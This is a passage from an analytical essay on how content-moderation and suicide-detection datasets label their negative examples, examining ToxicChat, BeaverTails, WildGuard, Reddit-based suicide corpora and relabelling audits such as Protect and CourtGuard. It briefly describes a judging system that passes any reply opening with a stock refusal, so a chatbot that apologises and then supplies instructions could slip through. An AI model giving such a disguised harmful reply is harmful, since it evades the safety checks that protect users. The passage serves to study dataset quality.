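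TensorFlow's card also describes about 50,000 comments that raters sorted into explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive, not offensive and not sure. These labels could help find polite abuse, although the card warns that they may have quality problems. The default download includes neither these labels nor the ones made with context, so anyone who loads "Civil Comments" that way gets labels from raters who saw each comment alone and judged it against a definition based on rudeness.

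### Chatbot prompts that nobody read

Comments are a poor guide to what people type into chatbots. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *ToxicChat*, a set of 10,166 prompts from a public demonstration of the open-source chatbot Vicuna. They found that a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments caught 19% of the toxic prompts, while one trained on ToxicChat's own examples caught 69%. Comments tend to state opinions, whereas prompts ask for things, and a prompt can ask politely for something harmful. One of their examples is a request for a ranking of races by IQ that includes "please" and "thanks".

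Four of the researchers annotated the prompts themselves. They counted offensive, sexist, hateful and some other undesired content as toxic, and added a separate label for jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. According to the paper, at least three of the four annotators had to agree on a prompt's label. But it also describes two people reading each prompt and settling disagreements by discussion, so the three-vote rule may apply only to a trial round. Where the rule does apply, a two-two split presumably leaves a prompt non-toxic, while the same split makes a news comment toxic under the usual cutoff. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) counts ties as unsafe in Aegis 2.0, another dataset of chatbot interactions.

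To save work, Lin and colleagues first ran the prompts through Perspective and labelled every prompt with a score below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it. In the first batch of 7,599 prompts, they labelled 4,668 this way. After some removals, they report 5,634 human-annotated prompts in the released dataset, which leaves 4,532 labelled non-toxic on the basis of their Perspective score alone. These make up about 48% of the dataset's "non-toxic" labels.

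The researchers had some evidence for this shortcut. They had already read 720 prompts in the trial round, and the cut-off would have missed only 1 of the 48 toxic ones. Perspective scored about 61% of the trial prompts, or around 437, below the cut-off, so the missed prompt was about 0.2% of these. At that rate, about 10 of the 4,532 unread prompts would be toxic, though allowing for chance, the number could plausibly be as high as 50. It could be higher still, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 720 prompts they tested it on.

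Even 50 mistakes among 4,532 labels would be a low error rate, but it matters which prompts are mislabeled. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat and 1.2% of the jailbreaks. A cut-off of 0.04 makes up for much of this weakness, because only prompts with very low toxicity scores fall below it. But any toxic prompts that do fall below it are likely to be polite or indirect, the kind that classifiers trained on comments are worst at detecting.

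Lin and colleagues tested classifiers only on prompts that people had read, so the test contains no unverified negatives. But this also excludes toxic prompts with very low Perspective scores, so missing them never counts against Perspective or any other classifier. The researchers did not restrict the training data in this way. They split the full dataset randomly in half, so about 2,270 unread prompts would have gone into the training half as negatives.

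Once Perspective closes, outsiders will not be able to repeat the automated part of the labelling. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company stopped accepting new users after February and is not offering to help existing users move to another tool. After December 31, 2026, anyone checking the unread prompts will in practice have to read them or use a different classifier.

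The ToxicChat label also applies only to the user's first prompt. A harmless question that led Vicuna to give a dangerous answer is still labeled "non-toxic". The researchers tried using the chatbot's reply to help detect toxic prompts, but this barely changed the F1 score, which was 72.6 out of 100 with the reply and 72.1 without it. The test did not measure whether the replies themselves were harmful.

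### Judging the question and the answer together

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge each question and its answer together. A pair is "safe" only if annotators find it "risk-neutral" for all 14 listed harms, which include violence, self-harm, financial crime, privacy violations and misinformation about safety. This is a much stronger claim than "non-toxic". Annotators have to consider each harm, and the list is public, so later users can see what it leaves out.

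A "safe" label on a question-answer pair doesn't mean that the question was harmless. If someone asks how to make methamphetamine, the pair is unsafe when the answer gives the steps, but it can be safe when the answer explains the dangers and suggests where to get help with addiction. Ji and colleagues chose this design so that moderation would allow a chatbot to respond constructively to a bad question, which a filter on prompts alone would block. But anyone who uses the questions from safe pairs as examples of safe prompts will teach a classifier that requests for drug recipes are fine.

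Many BeaverTails questions come from collections of prompts that people wrote to provoke chatbots into unsafe answers. The question-answer pairs labeled safe therefore include many near-miss negatives and probably few ordinary exchanges, such as a request for a chicken recipe. *CourtGuard* (2026), which checks dataset labels against written policies, attributes most of its disagreements with BeaverTails to the pairing of questions with answers and to differences between lists of harms.

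BeaverTails annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time, and 44.64% of the pairs in the larger release are labelled safe. If the agreement figure compares two annotators at a time, and they disagree equally often in each direction, a second annotator would label about one in five of the safe pairs unsafe. Agreement was higher in ToxicChat's trial round, at 96.11%, but mostly because toxic prompts are rare. Two people labelling at random in the same proportions as the annotators would agree 87% of the time on ToxicChat and 51% of the time on BeaverTails. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.71 for ToxicChat and 0.63 for BeaverTails on a scale where 1 is perfect, a smaller gap than in the raw figures.

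The two releases of BeaverTails also differ in how many people labelled each pair. In the smaller one, with 30,207 pairs, one crowdworker labelled each pair and a quality-control team reviewed the work. The larger one has 333,963 entries but only 99,734 different pairs, each judged by about three people. Each judgement seems to be listed as a separate entry, so the same pair could be labelled safe in one row and unsafe in another. A user who wants one label per pair has to choose a voting rule, as with Civil Comments.

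Labels can also change meaning when a later paper describes them. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead, Honesty Was Alive, and Safety Was Terrified* (2026) reports training on 27,186 "safe" pairs from the smaller release and testing on 3,021 "unsafe" ones. But according to Ji and colleagues, only 42.68% of the pairs in that release, about 12,900, are labeled safe. The later paper's two numbers are almost exactly 90% and 10% of the total, so they look like an ordinary split into training and test data. If the researchers used the dataset's labels unchanged, more than half of the pairs they describe as safe are labeled "unsafe".

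### Separate labels for prompt, reply and refusal

*WildGuard* (2024) avoids some of these problems by labelling separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write the courteous message to a friend, and the chatbot declines and gives the number of a crisis line. WildGuard's scheme would record a harmful prompt, a harmless reply and a refusal. In BeaverTails, the whole exchange could be labelled "safe". In ToxicChat, the label would depend only on the request and on whether Perspective scored it high enough for a person to read it.

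The third label is useful because a refusal is different from a harmless reply. A chatbot that refuses to share the chicken recipe has given a harmless reply but failed its user, and a developer who only had the reply label could not see this failure. A negative refusal label does not indicate whether the reply is safe, because the chatbot could have complied with either the recipe request or the methamphetamine one. Anyone who merges the three columns into a single "safe" column has to decide how to label each combination.

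OpenAI's moderation data use separate labels for different kinds of harm. Markov and colleagues list sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment among the categories their system detects. The released test data leave out a category when its label is unknown, so a record marked "no" for violence and self-harm, with no entry for hate, is labeled negative only for the first two.

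Software for loading datasets often has to fill the empty cell. If it enters a 0, the missing label looks like a negative label, and if it drops the record, it discards two good labels. A better option is to train or test each category only on the records that have a label for it.

Even a text marked "no" in every category has been checked only for the harms on that list. When Ji and colleagues described OpenAI's moderation service in 2023, it had seven categories, all concerned with hate, self-harm, sexual content or violence. A polite scam could fall in none of them and still count as unsafe in BeaverTails, whose categories include financial crime. The same text can therefore have different labels in two datasets without either label being a mistake.

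### Negatives by source

An easier way to fill the negative class is to take texts from a source that seems harmless. This idea is older than chatbots. Wulczyn and colleagues mention a proposal to build hate speech datasets from whole online communities, treating every comment from some communities as a positive example and every comment from others as a negative one. They also mention a project that used a small set of offensive tweets and a statistical model of topics to produce a training set of more than 650 million entries, too many for people to have read.

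Machine scores produce similar pools. After training their classifier, Wulczyn and colleagues used it to score all 63 million comments in their Wikipedia archive. They wanted to measure how common attacks are, and they had good reason to trust the classifier for this because it matched the combined judgement of three crowdworkers. A small error rate hardly affects such an estimate, provided that the errors roughly cancel out. But if someone used the low-scoring comments as "non-attacks" in a training set, each attack the classifier missed would be mislabelled as a negative.

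For chatbot datasets, general instruction sets are an obvious source of negatives. These are collections of ordinary requests and answers used to train a model to be helpful, such as Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. A developer who has plenty of harmful prompts but few harmless ones can add such a set and label all of it "benign". As with posts from a cooking forum, most of the labels will be correct. But however carefully the contributors wrote the texts, they are only presumed negatives unless someone has also checked them for the harms the classifier is supposed to detect.

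A helpful answer can also be harmful. Ji and colleagues had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They note that detailed instructions for making methamphetamine would rank as helpful and extremely harmful. A dataset selected for good answers to whatever people ask may include such instructions. *When the Model Said 'No Comment'* uses a different dataset to teach each quality, with 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a machine-generated instruction set, for helpfulness and BeaverTails for harmlessness.

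Randomly removing negatives doesn't lower the share that are mislabeled. Duchêne and colleagues randomly kept only 10% of the Civil Comments texts that had none of their six kinds of toxicity, so that about half of their 310,000 training examples were positive. This is a common way to stop a classifier from learning to label everything non-toxic. But if 3% of the original negatives were hidden positives, about 3% of the remaining ones would be too. The remaining negatives would be easier to check by hand, but there are still around 155,000 of them.

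The table gives the narrowest reading of a negative label in each dataset, assuming that the people who made it followed their own rules.

| Negative label | Who or what judged the text | What the label means |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, "not an attack" | At least ten crowdworkers, reading one comment | No majority saw a personal attack or harassment |
| Civil Comments, below 0.5 | Often four raters, reading one comment without its context | Fewer than half called it toxic |
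| ToxicChat, read by people | Researchers, reading the first prompt | They did not agree that the prompt was toxic |
| ToxicChat, unread | Perspective | The prompt scored below about 0.04 |
| BeaverTails, "safe" | One crowdworker per judgement, reading question and answer | The pair as a whole posed none of 14 listed risks |
| WildGuard, harmless prompt | Separate label for the prompt | The request was harmless; the reply may not be |
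| WildGuard, harmless reply | Separate label for the reply | The reply was harmless; the request may not be |
| OpenAI, "no" in one category | Annotators, for that category | The text did not have that harm |
| OpenAI, category missing | Unknown | Nothing |
| General instruction set, "benign" | Nobody, unless someone added a check | The text came from that source |

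## How suicide datasets fill their negative class

A widely used dataset for training suicide classifiers labels each post by the forum where it appeared. Its creator put it on Kaggle after finding no public dataset of this kind, according to the description copied in Baselight's *Suicide And Depression Detection*. It holds 232,074 posts from the discussion site Reddit. Half come from r/SuicideWatch, a support forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and are labeled "suicide". The other half come from r/teenagers, a general forum for adolescents, and are labeled "non-suicide". An earlier version described the r/teenagers posts as "normal conversations".

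Nobody had to read a post to label it, so all 116,037 negatives are presumed negatives. A teenager's post in r/teenagers about wanting to die is labeled "non-suicide". Mistakes in the other direction are likely too. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) quotes r/SuicideWatch's description of itself, which also invites people who are worried about someone else. A mother who asks there how to help her son would be in the positive class. The courteous message would be labeled "non-suicide" in r/teenagers and "suicide" in r/SuicideWatch, but r/SuicideWatch's moderators remove abusive posts, so the positive class probably contains few messages like it.

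In *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, Yeskuatov, Chua and Foo (2022) reviewed 26 studies and found three that labelled posts solely by the forum they came from. Researchers more often use r/SuicideWatch to find candidate posts and then have people annotate them. One dataset in the review takes its negatives from Reddit's most popular pages, while Mafi and Alam (2023), in *Suicidal Ideation Detection Reddit Dataset*, took theirs from r/CasualConversation, r/BenignExistence and r/CongratsLikeImFive. Those three forums are unlikely to contain either posts by people in despair or sober discussions of suicide.

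### Telling two forums apart

Classifiers do very well on the Kaggle dataset. The team that assembled it reached 94.2% accuracy, according to Yeskuatov and colleagues. *CautionSuicide* (Elsayed, ElSayed and Ozer, 2024) reports 94.33% with a small neural network, compared with 84.6% to 93.6% for nine earlier models. The network missed 5.2% of the "suicide" posts and flagged 6.1% of the "non-suicide" ones.

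A classifier can reach these figures without recognising suicidal thoughts, by using any difference between the two forums. A post about homework or a crush almost certainly comes from r/teenagers, while a long, serious post about an adult's divorce probably doesn't, whether or not its author is suicidal. The training data contain no ordinary adult conversation, so the classifier can't learn from them that a sad, middle-aged person may not be suicidal.

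A difference between forums can easily be mistaken for a sign of suicide risk, as post length shows. Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, found that the "suicide" posts in the Kaggle dataset are longer than the others and contain fewer emojis. They interpret the length as rumination and the missing emojis as emotional withdrawal. But Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, compared suicidal posts with posts from forums such as r/bipolar and r/TrueOffMyChest and found that the suicidal posts were shorter, averaging 851 characters against 1,053. Both datasets take their suicidal posts from r/SuicideWatch, but they use different comparison groups. A classifier that learned from the first dataset to treat length as a sign of suicidality would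 be relying on an association that is reversed in the second.

The mismatch matters more when the classifier is meant for use elsewhere. Elsayed and colleagues want to build theirs into a chatbot, initially for offenders under correctional supervision, and send its findings to the authorities responsible for them. These users are mostly adults answering prepared questions, so their messages won't resemble posts from either forum. Even if the error rates stayed the same, most alarms would be false. If self-harm were as rare as in the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled (0.04%), 40 of every 100,000 messages would be about it. The classifier would flag 38 of them and about 6,080 harmless messages. People under supervision may well be at higher risk than the average chatbot user, but the share of suicidal messages would hardly reach the 50% in the training data.

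### Suicide labels reused as depression labels

Karthiga and colleagues use the same posts to train a classifier for depression. They rename "suicide" as "at-risk" and "non-suicide" as "control", and report an accuracy of 91.2%. They accept that suicidality and depression are different things, and defend the change with an argument in three parts:

- Suicidal thoughts are among the diagnostic criteria for major depression in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, so a suicidal post is a sign of depression at its severe end.
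- The language of the "suicide" posts, with its absolute words, hopelessness and frequent "I" and "my", matches what earlier research found in the writing of depressed people.
- The classifier produces a risk score to help clinicians decide whom to assess, and does not diagnose anyone.

This is a reasonable defence of the positive label, since many people who write suicidal posts are probably depressed and a clinician would want to see them either way. But it doesn't justify the "control" label, which assumes that people without suicidal thoughts aren't depressed. Someone can meet the criteria for major depression without suicidal thoughts, because a diagnosis requires five of nine symptoms and suicidal thoughts are only one of them. If a 16-year-old writes in r/teenagers that she hasn't enjoyed anything for months, her post is a correct negative for suicidal thoughts but quite possibly a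 wrong one for depression. Calling the output a screening score makes this worse, if anything, because screening is meant to find people like her.

The researchers also tested the classifier on 3,900 posts from a separate collection, where its F1 score fell only from 0.914 to 0.882. They take this as confirmation that it generalises. But that collection's labels also come partly from forum membership, so the test can't rule out that the classifier recognises mental health forums.

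An earlier version of the Kaggle dataset had a separate depression class, taken from r/depression. The current version drops that class. A copy on Hugging Face, based on the earlier version and tagged "depression", has 200,000 posts from r/teenagers, r/SuicideWatch and r/depression. The r/teenagers posts have thus served as examples of "normal conversations", of "non-suicide" and of people without depression, and no new use required anyone to read them again.

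### Controls who use the same words

Negatives that mention suicide make a harder test. Ramírez-Cifuentes, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Suicidal Ideation on Social Media*, searched Twitter for 110 Spanish phrases related to suicide. A clinician then sorted 1,200 of the users who had posted such phrases, putting 115 in a risk group and 885 in a control group, and marking 200 as doubtful. If the clinician had had only two labels and had put the doubtful users in the control group, they would have made up 18% of it.

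The study compares 84 users at risk with two control groups of the same size. "Focused" controls use the vocabulary of suicide without seeming to be at risk: they report news about it, joke about it or offer support. "Generic" controls are random Twitter users. The researchers had annotators look at both groups again to remove anyone who might be at risk, so even the random users are checked negatives. (They were less strict with single tweets. To pick out the tweets worth showing to annotators, they trained a filter on random tweets as negatives, without reading them. As with the cooking forum, this is a fair bet.)

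A simple classifier based on word counts had a 91% chance of ranking a random at-risk user above a random generic control, but only an 81% chance of ranking one above a focused control. Better classifiers, which used only the features that differed most clearly between the groups, such as the time between tweets, scored 95% and 92% on the same measure. Training with generic instead of focused controls hardly changed their scores against focused controls (91% versus 92%). Each test involved only about 25 users per group, so small differences mean little, but the pattern suggests that easy negatives in the test data can inflate a classifier's score even when easy negatives in the training data don't make the classifier worse.

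Hasan and Saquer's benchmark suite falls between the two designs. Its suicide dataset has 37,821 posts from late 2022, with negatives from forums about social anxiety, bipolar disorder, personal confessions, self-confidence and geopolitics. The guidelines define a suicidal post as one with an overt intention, a past attempt or a concrete plan. Non-suicidal posts are either discussions of public matters, such as a celebrity's suicide, or casual conversation about things like politics, sports and holidays. The guidelines therefore give the news report on prevention a place in the negative class, which it lacks in the Kaggle dataset.

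Some posts fit neither definition. A post on r/bipolar by someone who is exhausted and can't see the point of going on may contain no intention, attempt or plan, but it isn't casual conversation either. With only two labels, such posts presumably become "non-suicidal" by default, and a forum for people with bipolar disorder probably has many of them. Two coders applied the guidelines to 756 of the posts, about 2%. Classifiers reach F1 scores of up to 93.14% on the dataset, so its more varied negatives haven't made it much harder to classify than the Kaggle one.

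### When people rate the risk

The University of Maryland (UMD) dataset replaces the two labels with four levels of risk. Shing and colleagues started with 11,129 Reddit users who had posted in r/SuicideWatch, and had annotators read the r/SuicideWatch posts of several hundred of them. The lowest level, "no risk", is defined as "I don't see evidence that this person is at risk for suicide." "Low risk" means that the person shows some possible risk factors, but the annotator doesn't really think they are at much risk. "Moderate" means there is a genuine risk of an attempt, and "severe" means there is a high risk of one in the near future.

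Despite the label's name, the definition of "no risk" describes only what the annotator saw and leaves open what a clinician might learn in person. The procedure is also cautious, since a post that suggests severe risk keeps the rating high even if a later one says the danger has passed.

Four experts in suicide assessment rated 245 of the users, all of whom the Kaggle method would label "suicide". By the experts' consensus, 36 of the 245 (15%) were at no risk and another 50 were at low risk. Paid crowdworkers rated the same people and tended to err towards higher risk, but of the 47 users they rated "no risk", the experts placed 18 at a higher level, including six at moderate risk and one at severe risk. The crowdworkers had detailed instructions, so instructions alone don't make a negative label trustworthy.

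UMD has a second kind of negative. For experiments on screening the general population, Shing and colleagues added an equal number of control users who had never posted in r/SuicideWatch or about twenty other mental health forums. Nobody rated these users, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that some have the condition being screened for. Merging "no risk" with "control" therefore combines users whom annotators assessed with users chosen only because they hadn't posted in certain forums.

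The ratings describe users, so they can mislead when applied to individual posts. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning* (Long, Cabral and colleagues, 2022) gave each of 1,105 posts its author's rating, which made 58% of them "severe risk" regardless of content. The negative label is more reliable than the positive ones when applied this way, because a user's rating is the highest that any group of their posts received. A "no risk" user therefore has no post in r/SuicideWatch that alarmed the annotators, while a "severe risk" user may have written several harmless ones.

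The same paper includes a set of 660 tweets labeled with a different default. Annotators began from "possibly concerning" and moved a tweet to "safe to ignore" only if they found no reasonable evidence of suicide risk. They did so for 293 tweets, or 44%. Under this rule, an annotator who can't decide leaves the tweet out of the negative class, whereas the Kaggle method puts posts there without anyone judging them. But the rule concerns only the author's own risk, so if the courteous message had turned up in the search, an annotator who followed the instructions could have marked it "safe to ignore".

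The lowest level in the 2024 Suicide Ideation Detection on Social Media Challenge is a weaker claim about a post than any of these. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Suicide Detection on Social Media* (Nguyen and Pham, 2024) gives its definition: "The post content has no explicit expression concerning suicide." This level is called "indicator", a name from an older five-level scheme in which it ranked above "supportive". The challenge has no "supportive" level, so a label that used to mean a warning sign is now the lowest one. The three levels above it are "ideation" (explicit suicidal expression without a plan), "behaviour" (a plan or self-harm) and "attempt" (a past attempt).

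These definitions depend on what the writer states. A post that hints at suicide without naming it belongs in "indicator", and a post that describes an old attempt belongs in "attempt" even if the writer is glad to have survived. Nguyen and Pham ran into the problem of old attempts when they used a language model to label more posts. They added a question about whether the writer had moved on, and lowered the posts where the writer had to "ideation". Lowering them to "indicator" gave worse results.

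Their procedure assigned the label "indicator" whenever the language model output "no" to three questions, one for each higher level. They then kept only the posts to which this model and two others assigned the same label. Of the 902 remaining posts, 411 (46%) were "indicator", compared with 129 of the 500 (26%) that people had labelled. The new posts may have been milder, but models probably also agree most easily on posts that never mention suicide outright. If so, filtering by agreement adds the most confident negatives and leaves out the doubtful ones.

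Both sets of ratings can be used to roughly check the accuracies of 94% on the Kaggle dataset. In UMD, "no risk" users wrote about 11% of the r/SuicideWatch posts that the experts read. If the same is true of the Kaggle "suicide" posts, and no post from r/teenagers is suicidal, a perfect judge of users' risk would disagree with 11% of the labels in one half of the dataset and score about 95%. The competition's posts also come from r/SuicideWatch, and 26% of them contain nothing explicit about suicide. If that share also holds for the Kaggle "suicide" posts, a perfect detector of explicit suicidal statements would score only 87%. Both scores are approximate because the periods and selection methods differ. Still, a classifier that scores 94% does about as well as the perfect judge of risk and better than the perfect detector of explicit statements, which is hard to explain unless it has learned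 to recognise the forum.

Scores on UMD itself are far lower. Most of the studies that Yeskuatov and colleagues list for it have F1 scores between 0.31 and 0.50, averaged over the four levels. Four levels are harder to predict than two, and the training set is small. The classifiers also can't use the easiest clue, because all the users they rate posted in the same forum.

### Risk to the writer and harm to the reader

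All of these labels record whether the author is at risk, so they don't show whether a text could harm someone who reads it, as the courteous message could. Conversely, a letter to a counsellor from a person in crisis may be harmless to others even though its author is at risk.

*Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) presents a Korean benchmark for judging whether suicide-related content could harm readers. Its 452 items come from social media, question-and-answer sites, support forums and online communities. Two medical professionals judged each item separately, considering any images and earlier messages as well as the text, and wrote down their reasons. A third joined them when they disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. The table paraphrases the five category definitions and shows where the four example texts would probably go.

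| Category | Definition | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Can actively encourage others to end their lives, or assist them | 65 | Courteous message |
| Harmful | Not as dangerous as illegal content, but clearly likely to lead ordinary readers to suicide or self-harm | 66 | None |
| Potentially harmful | May trigger suicide or self-harm in some people, but not in others, and may even help some | 163 | None |
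| Harmless | Not harmful, such as content that helps prevent suicide or gives neutral information about it | 59 | News report |
| Non-suicide | Unrelated to suicide | 97 | Recipe, obscene compliment |

(The published counts add up to 450, two short of the stated total.)

The courteous message ranks lowest on the author-risk scales but highest on this one, as "illegal". South Korean law has banned the spread of such content since 2019, and under the scheme moderators should report it to the police as well as to the site. The news report and the recipe, which both count as "non-suicide" or "no risk" elsewhere, get separate labels here. "Harmless" means that a medical professional judged the text to be about suicide but not harmful to a reader, while "non-suicide" means only that the text is about something else. Park and colleagues put a dash under harmfulness for "non-suicide" in their summary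 of the five categories, since the annotators weren't asked whether such a text was harmful in some other way.

Most of the "non-suicide" items are also better test material than random posts would be. The researchers collected nearly all their candidates by searching for words related to suicide or by going to forums where people discuss it, so many of the 97 are near-miss negatives. However, the set is small, and they used a language model to choose which candidates the professionals would see, so it can't be used to estimate how common each category is online.

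The largest category holds 163 items that the professionals could not judge harmful or harmless for every reader. Park and colleagues give the examples of vivid personal accounts and memorial pages, which can comfort one person and endanger another. Anyone who converts the benchmark to two labels has to label these items either harmful or not harmful. If they choose "not harmful", just over half of that class will be content that can harm some people.

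## What relabelling finds in the negative class

A dataset's documentation explains how harmful texts could end up in its negative class, but not how many did. To find out, someone has to judge some of the texts again and count the labels that change. The count depends on the texts chosen, the judges and the question they answer. If a negative label changes when judges answer the original question again, either the label was a mistake or the case is close. If it changes only when they answer a wider question, the original label may have been correct.

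### Asking the original question again

The Robin dataset has 1,104,711 Reddit posts and labels them by forum, the same shortcut the Kaggle dataset uses. Every post from r/SuicideWatch counts as suicidal, and every post from 13 other forums counts as non-suicidal. In *Robin*, DiPietro, Hazari and Vosoughi (2022) tested this shortcut by drawing 500 posts at random from each class. They asked five crowdworkers "Is the author of this social media post suicidal?" about each post and took the majority answer.

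The workers judged 13 of the 500 "non-suicidal" posts (2.6%) to be suicidal. The paper gives no margin of error, but the 95% confidence interval for a sample of this size is about 1.5% to 4.4%. The negative class has 883,770 posts, so workers like these would probably find between 13,500 and 39,000 suicidal posts in it.

The workers disagreed with the positive labels much more often, judging 102 of the 500 "suicidal" posts (20.4%) to be non-suicidal. DiPietro and colleagues conclude that, if anything, the dataset leans too far towards "suicidal", which they consider the less serious mistake. But the negative class is four times as large, so even a small error rate there means many mislabelled posts. If the workers were right, the dataset contains about 199,000 suicidal posts, and about 23,000 of them (12%) are in the negative class. In Elkan and Noto's terms, c is about 0.88.

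The 2.6% estimates how common suicidal posts are in 13 forums that are mostly about other things. It isn't an annotator error rate, because nobody had read the negative posts before this check. It also provides very little information about r/SuicideBereavement, the hardest of those forums. The dataset includes 3,305 posts from that forum as near-miss negatives, since people grieving after a suicide use many of the same words as people considering suicide, but a random sample of 500 negatives would include about two of them.

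The crowdworkers weren't experts and may have missed some suicidal posts, just as Shing and colleagues' crowdworkers missed some people at risk. But Shing and colleagues' crowdworkers rated only people who had posted in r/SuicideWatch, and a "no risk" rating was more likely to be wrong for one of those people than for someone writing about books.

*Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* (Aladağ, Muderrisoglu and colleagues, 2018) used better-qualified judges on fewer posts. Two psychiatrists read 175 posts from r/SuicideWatch, agreed on 93% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. They found that 25 posts (14.3%) were not suicidal. Some of the people who wrote these posts wanted advice about a suicidal friend or had questions about suicidal people. Others had thought about suicide in the past but no longer wanted to die, and a few posts were off topic.

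The psychiatrists counted a deeply depressed post as suicidal even if it never mentioned suicide, because its author had chosen to write in r/SuicideWatch. This may partly explain why they rejected fewer posts than the crowdworkers did, although with only 175 posts the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

One of the study's researchers, guided by the psychiatrists, judged 48 of 200 posts from r/depression to be suicidal, as well as 7 of 200 from r/Anxiety and none of 210 from r/ShowerThoughts, where people share idle ideas. If a dataset labelled all posts from these forums "non-suicidal", the label would be wrong for about 24% of the r/depression posts. For r/ShowerThoughts, the error rate would be at most about 1.4% by the 3/n rule.

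Choosing negatives by forum therefore involves a trade-off. A classifier needs posts like those in r/depression to learn the difference between misery and suicidal thoughts, but these are also the posts most likely to be mislabelled. Posts from r/ShowerThoughts are nearly always labelled correctly but teach the classifier little about that difference. Hasan and Saquer's largely unchecked negatives from forums about social anxiety and bipolar disorder could have an error rate close to the 3.5% that Aladağ and colleagues found in r/Anxiety, or close to the 24% they found in r/depression.

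### A review of 48,000 texts

The largest of these reviews gives the strongest support to negative labels. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe a moderation system made by their company, FutureAGI. To train it, they combined public datasets, including ToxicChat and ToxiGen, with private company data. They converted every label to "passed" or "failed" for one of four problems: toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection (text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions). They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to reassess each item and propose a label with an explanation. They checked samples of these proposals but don't report how many they read or how often they disagreed.

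Gemini's label differed from the original for 20.9% of the 48,218 texts. It changed 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 from "passed" to "failed". The paper doesn't make clear whether its class totals describe the labels before or after the review, so Gemini overturned either 1.3% of the original passes and 46% of the original fails, or 1.9% of the passes and 32% of the fails.

Avinash and colleagues attribute many of the bad labels to keywords. In an early check, they found that annotations often reflected the presence of certain words rather than the meaning of the whole text. Labelling by keyword would mark the obscene compliment as toxic because of its swear word. It should also mark a lot of polite abuse as non-toxic, but Gemini found little of that.

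Leniency could explain why Gemini overturned many fails and few passes. But Gemini would have to be very lenient to change the conclusion. If 10% of the passed texts were violations, it must have missed more than four in five of them. Gemini was also given each text without the surrounding conversation. The paper cites earlier research in which about 5% of posts had the wrong label when annotators ignored context, and Gemini would have missed those cases too.

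The images had far more bad passes. Gemini changed 1,353 of 17,004 images from "passed" to "failed", which is between 12% and 15% of the original passes. That is at least six times the rate for text, with the same model and the same researchers. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Gemini may simply be stricter with images, or the original image labels may have been worse. In either case, the low error rate for text doesn't carry over to other kinds of data. (Gemini also moved 2,104 images from "failed" to "passed", but the researchers say they kept every original "failed" label on images. The published counts therefore seem to include proposals that they rejected.)

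### Judging by a written policy

*CourtGuard* applies a single standard to eight safety datasets that originally used different ones. One language model argues that a chatbot's reply breaks a written policy, another defends the reply, and a third decides. The policies come from OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes safety tests. When the verdict contradicted a dataset's label, three people reviewed the case. They changed the label only if all three agreed with the system's reasoning.

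They changed 14.67% of the labels in the BeaverTails sample and 14.44% (39 of 270) in the ToxicChat sample. The main text gives the BeaverTails sample as 180 pairs, and the appendix gives it as 150. The appendix must be right, because 14.67% matches 22 pairs out of 150 but no whole number out of 180, and because the eight samples add up to the reported total of 1,785 only if BeaverTails has 150.

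These figures do not show how many harmful texts annotators missed. All five BeaverTails examples in the appendix are changes from "unsafe" to "safe", including a description of foxglove that mentions its toxicity and a comparison of injuries from pellet guns and BB guns. The main text emphasises missed harmful texts, but one of its examples, a reply that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes, comes from another dataset.

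The published scores suggest that these examples are typical. ShieldGemma 9B, a moderation model that rated most of the BeaverTails sample safe, matched 18% of the old labels and 33% of the new ones. That increase is about 22 of the 150 pairs, the same as the number of changed labels, so nearly all of the changes must have been from "unsafe" to "safe". A similar calculation suggests that roughly three quarters of the ToxicChat changes went in that direction. In HarmBench, a collection of attacks on chatbots, more labels changed to "unsafe" than to "safe".

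The BeaverTails result provides almost no evidence about that dataset's negative labels. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that about 140 of the 150 pairs were originally labelled "unsafe", which leaves only about ten "safe" labels to check.

Across the eight datasets, the audit raised the number of "safe" labels from 968 to 986, but more than 18 labels changed in each direction. One version of the system flagged 811 texts, of which 683 had an "unsafe" label before the audit and 722 had one afterwards. At least 39 of the 968 "safe" labels (4.0%) must therefore have changed to "unsafe". Since the number of "safe" labels still rose by 18, at least 57 of the 817 "unsafe" labels (7.0%) must have changed to "safe".

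The true share of texts labelled "safe" that break the policies could be well above 4.0%, because the auditors read only the texts on which the system and the dataset disagreed. This version of the system agreed with 840 of the "safe" labels, so the auditors would not have seen any harmful texts among those 840. The system also passes any reply that contains a stock refusal, such as an apology for not being able to assist, without further analysis. It could therefore miss a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions anyway, although the paper reports that the auditors corrected some replies of this kind.

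However, the system's flags were often wrong by the auditors' standards. This version flagged 128 texts labelled "safe", and 89 flagged texts still had that label after the audit. Relabelling a dataset from these flags alone would have introduced many changes that the auditors did not make.

The audit also favours the system that selected the cases. A label could change only if the system had disagreed with it, so nearly every change raised the system's score. This version's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 90.7%, while LlamaGuard 4, a rival moderation model, rose less, from 75.5% to 78.4%. The new labels may well be better than the old ones, but they aren't a neutral basis for comparing systems.

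### When both labels are right

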